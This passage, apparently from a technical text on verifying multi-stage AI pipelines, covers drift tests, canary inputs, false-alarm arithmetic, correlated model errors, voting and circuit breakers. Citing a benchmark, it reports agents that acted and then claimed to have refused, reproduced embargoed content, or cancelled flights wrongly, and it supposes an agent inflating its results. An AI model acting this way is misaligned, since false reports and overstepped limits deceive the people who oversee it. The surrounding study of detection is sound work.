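A stage's inputs can each look acceptable while their overall pattern has changed. A distribution test compares a recent window of values with a reference window from a period when the pipeline worked well. The population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores, does this in four steps:

1. Divide the possible values into bins.
2. Calculate the share of reference values in each bin, eᵢ, and the share of recent values, aᵢ.
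3. For each bin, multiply the difference between the shares by the logarithm of their ratio.
4. Add up the results.

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ)·ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The index is zero when the two distributions are identical. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The table applies the index to the average similarity of the documents retrieved for each question. The shares are invented, but the averages they imply are close to the 0.78 and 0.41 of the re-indexing incident.

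| Average similarity | Reference | Ordinary week | After re-indexing | Added to the index after re-indexing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 80% | 3.46 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 14% | 18% | 17% | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40% | 42% | 2% | 1.14 |
| 0.8 and above | 45% | 38% | 1% | 1.67 |
| **PSI** | | **0.03** | **6.28** | |

The first row, for example, contributes (0.80 − 0.01)·ln(0.80/0.01) = 0.79 × 4.38 = 3.46. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and needs no bins. Here it is at least 0.82, because 15% of the reference values and 97% of the recent ones lie below 0.7.

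The test can detect a shift this large before bad values fill its window. Suppose it covers the latest 300 questions and the system answers 1,000 a day. The test's index would pass 0.25 once about 38 of the 300 questions had gone to the new index, less than an hour after the change.

Smaller windows detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the reference window is large, chance alone produces an average index of roughly (number of bins − 1)/n for a window of n values. With four bins, that is 0.01 for 300 values and 0.1 for 30, which is the upper limit of the stable range. A pipeline that processes four filings a week can hardly use the method.

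A fixed threshold needs no window. Paul and Nandy's test system has a gate that passes documents to the next stage only if their average similarity is at least 0.62. The same threshold would probably have stopped most questions from the first minutes of the incident, since the new average was 0.41. It would also have blocked some ordinary questions that match few documents.

Distribution tests react to any change, including harmless ones. Embedding models score similarity on different scales, so even a correct switch to a new model on both sides could trigger the index and the threshold. The team would then need to collect a new reference window and recalibrate.

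### Canary inputs

A canary input is a test case with a known answer, which the pipeline processes regularly alongside its real work. In the financial pipeline, a canary could be an old filing whose figures a person has checked. In the re-indexing incident, it could have been a question paired with the one document that answers it. The re-indexing job could have run twenty such questions against the new index before it went live, and kept the old index if the expected documents did not come back.

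If a fault makes a share f of answers wrong, the probability that at least one of k independent canaries detects it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Five canaries have a 97% chance of detecting a fault that makes half of all answers wrong, but even twenty have only an 18% chance if 1% of answers are wrong.

Faults at a model's provider can affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Twenty canaries sent at the peak would have had a 97% chance of including at least one affected request, though a canary reveals a fault only if its answer is wrong.

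A one-letter prompt can also be enough to detect that a model has changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models. They averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference between the two averages across tokens. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so they reported a change only when this difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

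In just over four months, monitoring revealed 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only its output text. They look for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the first word of the answer, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at its least random setting. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. They recorded 50 answers per prompt as a reference, then collected three new ones a day.

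With only three answers, if two words are equally likely, all three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), which would look like a broken tie. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts, all of which would agree by chance only about once in 1,000 days, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, stating that the provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

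These methods show that a model has changed, but not whether the change may have made its answers better or worse, so an alarm is a good reason to run the canaries with known answers. Canaries have the opposite blind spot to distribution tests, because their inputs never change. If companies adopt a new layout for their filings, an extraction stage can keep reading the old canary filings correctly while misreading every new one.

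A canary can also contain a deliberate error, which tests the gate instead of the stage. Wu's team tested every new check this way, breaking the system on purpose to see whether the check would fire. One did not, and that led them to 67 existing checks that had been running an empty piece of code for months and reporting success every time.

### Writing the checks automatically

Writing contracts by hand is slow, and engineers have long tried to automate it. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Breck and colleagues at Google described a system that drafts a schema from existing data, tests each new batch against it and alerts engineers to anomalies. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) let programmers attach conditions to the steps of a language-model pipeline. When an output failed a condition, the program retried with the error message in the prompt.

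*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions to check from the edits developers make to their prompts. A developer who adds "don't mention race" has probably seen an output that mentioned it. SPADE used GPT-4 to turn each edit into candidate checks, then had to choose among them because a handful of edits often produced more than 50.

The choice of checks matters because false alarms add up. Shankar and colleagues, who developed SPADE, define the false failure rate as the share of correct outputs that a check rejects. If ten checks each reject 2% of correct outputs independently, together they reject 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). SPADE used about 75 labelled examples per pipeline to search for the smallest set of checks that catches enough of the known bad outputs and keeps the combined false failure rate below a limit. On nine pipelines, it selected 14% fewer checks and had a 21% lower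 false failure rate than simpler selection methods.

Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *PROMPTEVALS*, collected 2,087 prompts from developers and had GPT-4o write criteria for each, about six per prompt. After its first attempt, reviewers had to add 1.35 criteria per prompt and remove 1.1. Two further passes by GPT-4o, one to add missing criteria and one to remove bad ones, cut the corrections to fewer than 0.02 additions and 0.2 removals per prompt. For a prompt that summarises a financial table, "no more than five highlights" is a good criterion because a program can count them, while "specific and not overly broad" is too vague to measure. The correction counts measure the quality of the criteria, not how often the resulting checks would reject a correct summary.

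*Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from large collections of tables instead of from prompts. One rule applies when at least 95% of the values in a column consist of a number, a space and a unit, and flags the rest. In a column of weights in ounces, it flagged the entry "0.05%". For names and places, a value that a classifier doesn't recognise may just be rare, like the first name Omayra. Auto-Test therefore sets the score for flagging a value far below the score for recognising one. Its rule for countries applies if 85% of the values score above 0.75 on a country classifier, and flags only values that score below 0.01, such as the misspelling "Liechstein".

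In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 infer a contract for each of 100 invented tools, stating what the tool needs and produces, so that an agent would see a tool only when its preconditions were met. With contracts learned from documentation, the right tool was visible in 84.1% of steps. In 7.8% of steps no tool was visible, which amounts to a false alarm that stops the work. For instance, the documentation said that a calendar search returns a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event.

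Adding records of earlier runs removed every such error. But those records came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, and the test also followed correct solutions, so a perfect score was to be expected.

### How often the checks raise false alarms

Several studies report no false alarms, but their samples are small. Gupta's hand-written contracts blocked none of 10 harmless requests, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of tests for agents written in Java, rejected none of 25 correct cases, so its rate could be as high as 11% at the same confidence level.

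*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its own rules for detecting skipped steps when a model extracts values from technical datasheets. The rules flagged none of 207 sound runs. Because many of those runs repeated the same tasks, the paper puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 4% or 11%, depending on how it groups the runs, rather than the 1.4% that 207 independent runs would give. The rules also caught all 50 faults planted in runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers had created those faults by withholding exactly the tools that the rules check for.

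General-purpose rules can raise many more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study by Katsaros in which generic rules for tool-using agents fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. A check with the same false-alarm rate would reject about 287 correct figures a day in the invented pipeline, where 20 of the 1,000 daily figures are wrong. Even if the check caught all 20, only about one alarm in 15 would be real, and a circuit breaker that counted those alarms would trip every day.

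Making a detection rule stricter can reduce false alarms, but the rule may then miss more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used past runs of a programming agent to learn how much repetition usually precedes a failure. At a strict setting, every alarm was correct, but the rule caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 13.6% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms would be higher in a system where fewer runs fail. On two other datasets, the rules fired too often to be useful.

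Detection remains difficult when a language model does it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested whether models could find faults in records of agent runs. Of 25 fault-free runs, the small Qwen3-1.7B wrongly flagged 24, Qwen3-14B one and DeepSeek-v4-pro three. Faults in the data were among the hardest to identify, because data can be well formed even when its contents are wrong.

### False outputs that meet every contract

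Contracts can catch some false figures without access to the filing. Revenue minus the cost of goods sold equals gross profit, so the extraction stage could copy all three figures and a postcondition could check that they agree. If the filing gives revenue of $100 billion and gross profit of $36.9 billion, the cost must be $63.1 billion, and the postcondition would reject a figure of $71.2 billion.

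Now suppose the extraction stage reads the wrong column and copies all three of last year's figures, including a cost of about $65.7 billion, but labels them with this year's date. The figures still add up, because last year's accounts were consistent too. The format, currency and scale are right, the cost is in a plausible range, and the date passes the freshness check. One company's figures barely change a distribution, and the canary filings are still extracted correctly.

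In Paul and Nandy's collection, 22% of incidents involved outputs like this, with a valid structure but the wrong meaning. A similar error can come from outside the pipeline. *AgentTrustCI* checks an agent's statements against what its tools returned, but according to its limitations section, an agent can pass this check by accurately repeating a tool's factual error. To detect last year's cost under this year's date, a verifier has to check the column heading in the filing.

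## Checking whether an output is true

A verifier that reads the column headings in the filing could notice when last year's cost appears under this year's date. It would also sometimes misread a heading and miss an error or reject a correct figure. A verifier's detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs it flags, so the escape probability is 1 − d. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs it flags.

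### How much a flag means

The chance that a flagged output is wrong depends on both rates and on the base rate, e, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the three numbers.

Suppose a stage produces 1,000 figures and 5% of them are wrong. The verifier flags 75% of the wrong figures and 5% of the correct ones, and a gate blocks whatever the verifier flags. Of the 50 wrong figures, the gate blocks 37.5 on average and releases 12.5. Of the 950 correct figures, it blocks 47.5 and releases 902.5. It therefore blocks 85 figures, of which 44% are wrong, and releases 915, of which 1.4% are wrong. In general:

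P(wrong | blocked) = e·d / [e·d + (1 − e)·f]

P(wrong | released) = e·(1 − d) / [e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·(1 − f)]

The gate has cut the share of wrong figures from 5% to 1.4%. But more than half of its alarms are false, because correct figures outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1 and the gate flags a small share of the correct ones. The table shows the same verifier at different base rates.

| Wrong before the check | Wrong among blocked figures | Wrong among released figures |
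|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 44% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 79% | 6% |
| 50% | 94% | 21% |

The last row shows what happens after an upstream stage breaks. Almost every flag is right, but a fifth of the figures the gate releases are wrong. The gate can no longer protect the next stage, so a circuit breaker has to stop the flow.

Suppose 5% of figures are wrong and a checker detects 75% of them. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of correct flags from 44% to 80%, but the share of released figures that are wrong only falls from 1.4% to 1.3%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5% and the detection rate rises to 95% instead, only 0.3% of released figures are wrong, though half of all flags are still false. A team that spends its days reviewing false alarms should therefore work on the false-alarm rate, while one that keeps finding errors in finished reports should work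 on detection.

The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires a sample of wrong outputs. If a person checks 1,000 random figures and finds 50 wrong, an estimate of 75% for d has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The estimate of f, based on the 950 correct figures, has a margin of at most about 1.4 points. Planting errors gives a larger sample, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

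### What the verifier compares the output with

A verifier needs something to hold the output against, and its choice largely determines which errors it can detect.

| Verifier | Compares the output with | Error it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The stage's own second look | The same input, read by the same model | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Another model | What that model finds plausible | A plausible figure that is false |
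| Check against the source | The filing or database record | A faithful copy of the wrong passage |
| Executed test | The result of running the code or calculation | False input |
| Formal proof checker | The rules of logic | A correct proof of a different statement |

Only the check against the source would reliably show that the cost of $71.2 billion is false. A second model would rate the figure as plausible. A program that reran the analysis would get the same 8.3% rise, and a proof checker could certify the arithmetic, because both would start from the false figure.

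Models that judge an output by reading it can raise few false alarms, as Qwen3-14B did in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, but they cannot detect what the text leaves out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents hold back when a task should not go ahead. GPT-5.4 judged each agent's final message, and a program searched the log of tool calls for the action that the agent should not have taken. In 115 runs, the message read like a refusal although the agent had already acted. The log search caught 98 of these. The other 17 came from tasks that the researchers scored on the message alone.

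A model may not use a source even when it has it at hand. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop and ask. Each task also has a matching task without the problem, in which the agent should go ahead, and a pair counts as solved only if the agent handles both correctly. On pairs with conflicting evidence, the 17 models solved 28% on average, ranging from 15% for GPT-5.1 to 40% for Claude Opus 4.7. A few lines of code comparing the two dates would have caught the conflict in the policy task every time.

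Liu and colleagues also used executed tests to build the benchmark. An AI pipeline wrote the tasks, a program replayed the correct sequence of tool calls in a working environment, and models from other families looked for flaws. Three people then examined 100 of the surviving pairs and judged 94%, 96% and 98% well designed, so 2% to 6% of the released tasks still had faults. The annotators did not examine the rejected tasks, so these figures correspond to the 1.4% in the Bayes example, not to a detection rate.

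### When two checks miss the same error

A natural response to an imperfect verifier is to add another. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 10%. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones. With m = 10%, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%. At 0.5 it is 5.5%, so the second check has removed less than half of the errors that the first one missed.

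Two checks also raise more false alarms than one if either can block an output. With two independent copies of the verifier from the Bayes example, blocking a figure when either flags it cuts the share of released figures that are wrong from 1.4% to 0.4%, but only a third of the blocked figures are wrong. If both must flag a figure to block it, 92% of the blocked figures are wrong, but so are 2.3% of the released ones, which is more than with one verifier. Correlation between the checks reduces both the benefit and the drawback of adding a second one.

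Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This is more informative than overall agreement, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. The correlation was higher between models from the same developer and between models with the same base architecture, so a checker from another company is a better choice than one closely related to the model that wrote the output. The correlation was also higher between models that were individually more accurate. Part of that may be harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and better models may choose them more often. Even so, replacing both a stage and its checker with stronger models could make their remaining errors more alike.

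*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With four options and random errors, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

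The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because weaker models also voted and nobody knows which model is best without an answer key. But voting would have done far better if the models' errors had been independent. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

For numerical estimates, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the average at 0.78. When n equally good estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

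n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent estimates, and three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the shared error lies in the events: even perfect forecasters all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. A figure in a filing has no such randomness.

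A second check helps most when it uses different information from the first. A program that searches the filing for the number 71.2 can also fail, for instance if the filing states its figures in thousands, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same outputs as a model that judges by plausibility.

### Voting on a million steps

The easiest way to check a model's output is to ask the same model again. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how well this can work under good conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of different-sized disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks to another peg takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575, and a single mistake ruins the solution.

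MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It then passes the winning position to the next step.

Suppose each call is right with probability p, and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with a wrong votes and a + k right ones. Its probability is pᵃ⁺ᵏ·(1 − p)ᵃ. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pᵃ·(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever the value of a. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins the vote, and its probability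 of winning is

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect solution. For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect solution | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

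Each additional vote of lead takes about one more call per step and makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would need a lead one or two votes larger. Voting is much less efficient when the model is often wrong. At p = 0.6, getting a single step right 99.9% of the time requires a lead of 18, which takes about 90 votes.

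Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and the small model GPT-4.1-mini, which made on the order of one error per 1,000 steps. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% probability of a perfect solution, and their one full run solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The steps have to be small for two reasons. First, if one call had to produce 1,000 moves, each right with probability 0.99, only about one call in 23,000 would return a fully correct sequence, and the others would still cost money. Second, voting only works if correct answers match. Two correct moves in the puzzle are identical, but two correct paragraphs about a company's costs almost never are. In the financial pipeline, voting suits the extraction of one figure at a time, and the writing stage would need another program or model to decide which paragraphs agree.

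### Why the votes have to be independent

The formula assumes that every call has the same chance of being right, whatever the other calls returned. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong in both runs. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors. That is enough to rule out a model that usually repeats its mistakes, but a model that repeats a fifth of them could still have shown no repeats.

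The full run was a stronger test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers accepted long answers and used a program to repair formatting mistakes. The error rate rose to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. A model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to write too much or break the format, so both were signs of an error.

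MAKER discards any answer that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the format, even if a program could easily recover the move from it, and calls the model again. This made little difference to the average error rate, since few answers were that long, but it reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong. Some shared errors remained, and one step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Many pipelines instead repair malformed output automatically and so lose a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

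Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where the assumption fails badly. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a single row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave the models the correct strategy, made a separate call for each move and accepted a move only when it had a three-vote lead. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the puzzle in 100% of runs at n = 14, 0% at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16.

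Length can't explain that pattern, since the puzzle with n = 16 has 33 more moves than the one with n = 15. The cause was a few hard steps on which the model was wrong more than half the time, among many on which it was almost never wrong. Voting favours the more common answer, so it makes errors on those hard steps more likely. If an unusual table layout leads the extraction stage to the wrong column in 60% of calls, voting until one figure leads by three votes selects the wrong figure 77% of the time and makes it look strongly confirmed. Requiring a lead of ten votes raises that to 98%.

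Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is a system called LEAD, which accepts a move if the first votes on it all agree. Otherwise, it has the model generate the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes its votes from these longer answers. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved n = 15 in every run and n = 17 in 80%, where ordinary voting had again scored 0%. But Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD on n = 14, solving it in 84% of runs, compared with 100% with ordinary voting. Because LEAD accepts unanimous votes, it would also accept a mistake that the model makes every time.

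Different models had trouble with largely different steps. This seems to contradict the results on Colombian law, but errors in the two tasks have different sources. A legal question can have a wrong option that looks right to anyone with a general knowledge of law, and models trained on similar text will tend to pick it. The position of a few counters on a row has no wrong answer that looks right in this way. Errors in reading tables could be of either kind, so a team should measure how often its two models make the same extraction error before it relies on their agreement.

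### Whether a stage can flag its own failure

The stage that produced an output has access to its input and the tool results, so it may detect a problem that no later stage can. A pipeline could block any output that the stage flags as doubtful. AGENTABSTAIN gives an idea of how reliable this signal is, using 263 pairs of tasks that cover eight reasons to stop, including a missing detail in the request, a failed tool and contradictory evidence.

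On average, the 17 models stopped correctly in 59.1% of the tasks that called for it and went ahead correctly in 80.6% of the others. Used as a verifier, such an agent would have a detection rate of 59% and a false-alarm rate of at most 19%. If 5% of a pipeline's tasks should stop, as few as one in seven of the agent's flags would be right, and 2.6% of the tasks that went ahead should have stopped. This improves on 5%, but by less than the verifier in the Bayes example does, and with more false alarms.

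Individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.0% of cases and went ahead correctly in 76.5%, compared with 43.6% and 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, but later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at stopping as they got better at completing tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, and this uneven record is a reason to test them on stopping as well as on completing tasks.

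In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's reply. GPT-5.4, for example, mentioned that a document was labelled confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the protected content. In other runs, agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

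How the agent fails matters to the next stage. In 17.8% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took no harmful action but didn't report a problem. A person reading the answer might work out what happened, but a program would receive an incomplete output with no flag. In 19.7% the agent went ahead. In 2.6% it acted and then claimed it had refused, which is worse than giving no flag.

A stage can also overstate its results. Suppose an agent tests a new way of training AI models, and its write-up reports a larger improvement than its experiments showed. A later stage that received only the write-up would build on the inflated figure. If it also received the code, it could repeat the measurement.

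A pipeline can reasonably hold an output when the stage that produced it reports a problem, because the report is very easy to collect and may contain information that no other check has. If the stage reports no problem, that is weak evidence that the output is right.

### Mixed verification in 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with code for Lean, a proof assistant. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps for a person to check, so software such as Lean checks them and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

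The other manuscripts had no such check. OpenAI warned in its notes to the collection that results without a formal version might contain errors, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. For an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model wrote a Lean proof of each of the ten results.

Lean comes closer than any other verifier to detecting 100% of errors, but only errors in the proof of the statement in the code. Somebody still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, shows how the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement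 is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and Lean will accept no proof of it.

A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a pipeline that treated every theorem with Lean code as formally verified would have mislabelled about 13% of these theorems.

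Comparing statements can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its formal statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean has to process it to the end. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author first ran out of memory trying to compile them and declined to vouch for the proof. In pipeline terms, the author failed closed by not counting an unfinished check as approval. The code compiled after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

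Formal checking now takes much less time. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines in 11 days. But most stages of a business pipeline have no theorem to prove. Lean could confirm that $71.2 billion is 8.3% more than last year's cost, but not that the company's filing contains that number.

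OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements among other changes. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that it was unsurprising that one error had spread to three papers, and that more errors would probably come to light.

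None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is hardly evidence that formal checking works. All three withdrawals go back to a single error, and about 55% of all the manuscripts lacked Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more often than not be in an unchecked one. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the checked results.

The case also shows that checking each manuscript by itself can miss errors in what it assumes. The two dependent papers took the construction for granted, so a reader could have checked every step of their own reasoning without finding a mistake. A Lean version of either paper would have had to prove the construction or explicitly list it as an assumption.

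## When the breaker trips and how it resets

The three states of a circuit breaker take their names from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. A closed breaker therefore lets outputs through, an open one stops them, and a half-open one tests whether it can close again.

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, describe a program that forwards requests from several AI coding agents to the model they share. Its breaker reacts to dropped connections and server errors. With the default settings of April 2026, a breaker of this kind works as follows:

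```
window = 20 results      minimum = 20 results
threshold = 50% failures cooldown = 10 seconds
state = CLOSED           results = empty

for each request:
    if state is OPEN and the cooldown has passed:
        state = HALF_OPEN            # this request is the probe
    else if state is not CLOSED:
        refuse the request and go to the next one

    outcome = send the request

    if state is HALF_OPEN:
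        if outcome is a success: state = CLOSED, results = empty
        else:                    state = OPEN, restart the cooldown
    else:
        add outcome to results, keep only the latest 20
        if results has at least 20 entries and 50% are failures:
            state = OPEN, start the cooldown
```

The minimum count prevents a trip when the first request of the day fails and the failure rate is briefly 100%. While the breaker is open, agents get an immediate refusal with a note on when to try again.

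AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives similar example settings, in which the breaker trips at 50% errors within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, then sends a probe every 30 seconds. It also recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it, so that agents don't each have to discover the same outage. A window measured in seconds suits busy services. A pipeline that produces one output every two minutes would never have more than one result in a 60-second window, so its window should cover a set number of outputs instead.

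The HiveMind experiments provide little evidence about the breaker itself. Agyemang and colleagues used a simulated server, and one of 11 agents failed when they switched off the component that contains the breaker. With the complete system, no agents failed in that experiment, but two of 11 failed in another run of the same scenario, so a difference of one agent could be chance.

### A breaker that counts wrong answers

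Like Fowler's breaker, HiveMind's would count the false cost of $71.2 billion as a success. Paul and Nandy conclude that a breaker for AI stages has to monitor the quality of the content as well as error codes. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) takes the same approach and treats a verifier's rejection as a failure signal. Two parts of the algorithm change:

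```
outcome = failure if the gate blocks the output, otherwise success

when the breaker is OPEN and the cooldown has passed:
    run 20 inputs with known answers through the stage
    if all 20 answers are right: state = CLOSED, results = empty
    else: double the cooldown and restart it
```

HiveMind can probe with one ordinary request because a dropped connection is easy to recognise, but a wrong figure is harder to spot. If half of a stage's outputs are wrong, and the gate passes all the correct ones and a quarter of the wrong ones, a single ordinary output would pass 62.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), and the breaker would close with the fault still there. Checking canary inputs doesn't depend on the gate, because their correct answers are already on file. A stage that is wrong half the time has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 out of 20 canaries right.

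Smaller faults are harder to rule out. A stage that is wrong 10% of the time gets all 20 checks right in 12% of probes. With a probe every ten seconds, the breaker would close after about 80 seconds on average, while the stage is still faulty. The cool-down should therefore grow after each failed probe. Microsoft's guidance page *Circuit Breaker* suggests starting with a few seconds and then increasing to a few minutes.

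The filings with known answers also have to include examples of whatever caused the trip. If the set contains only old canary filings, a breaker that tripped because of a new layout would close at the first probe. Someone has to read a few of the blocked filings and add them to the set with their correct answers.

A breaker need not restore the full flow after one successful round. The networking library TChannel marks a connection healthy only after a set number of successful probes, according to its *Circuit Breaking* documentation. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) proposes returning traffic to a recovered tool gradually, over several successful calls, but did not test this design.

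A verifier can also crash and give no result. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system's safety probe fails open in this case but alerts the operator after three failures in a row. A content breaker could likewise count missing results separately, so that a broken verifier isn't mistaken for a broken stage.

### Choosing the threshold

If each output fails its check independently with probability p, the number of failures in a window of 20 follows the binomial distribution. The chance of at least ten failures is

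Σₖ₌₁₀²⁰ C(20, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 outputs fail.

| Share of outputs that fail | Chance of at least 10 failures in 20 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 in a trillion |
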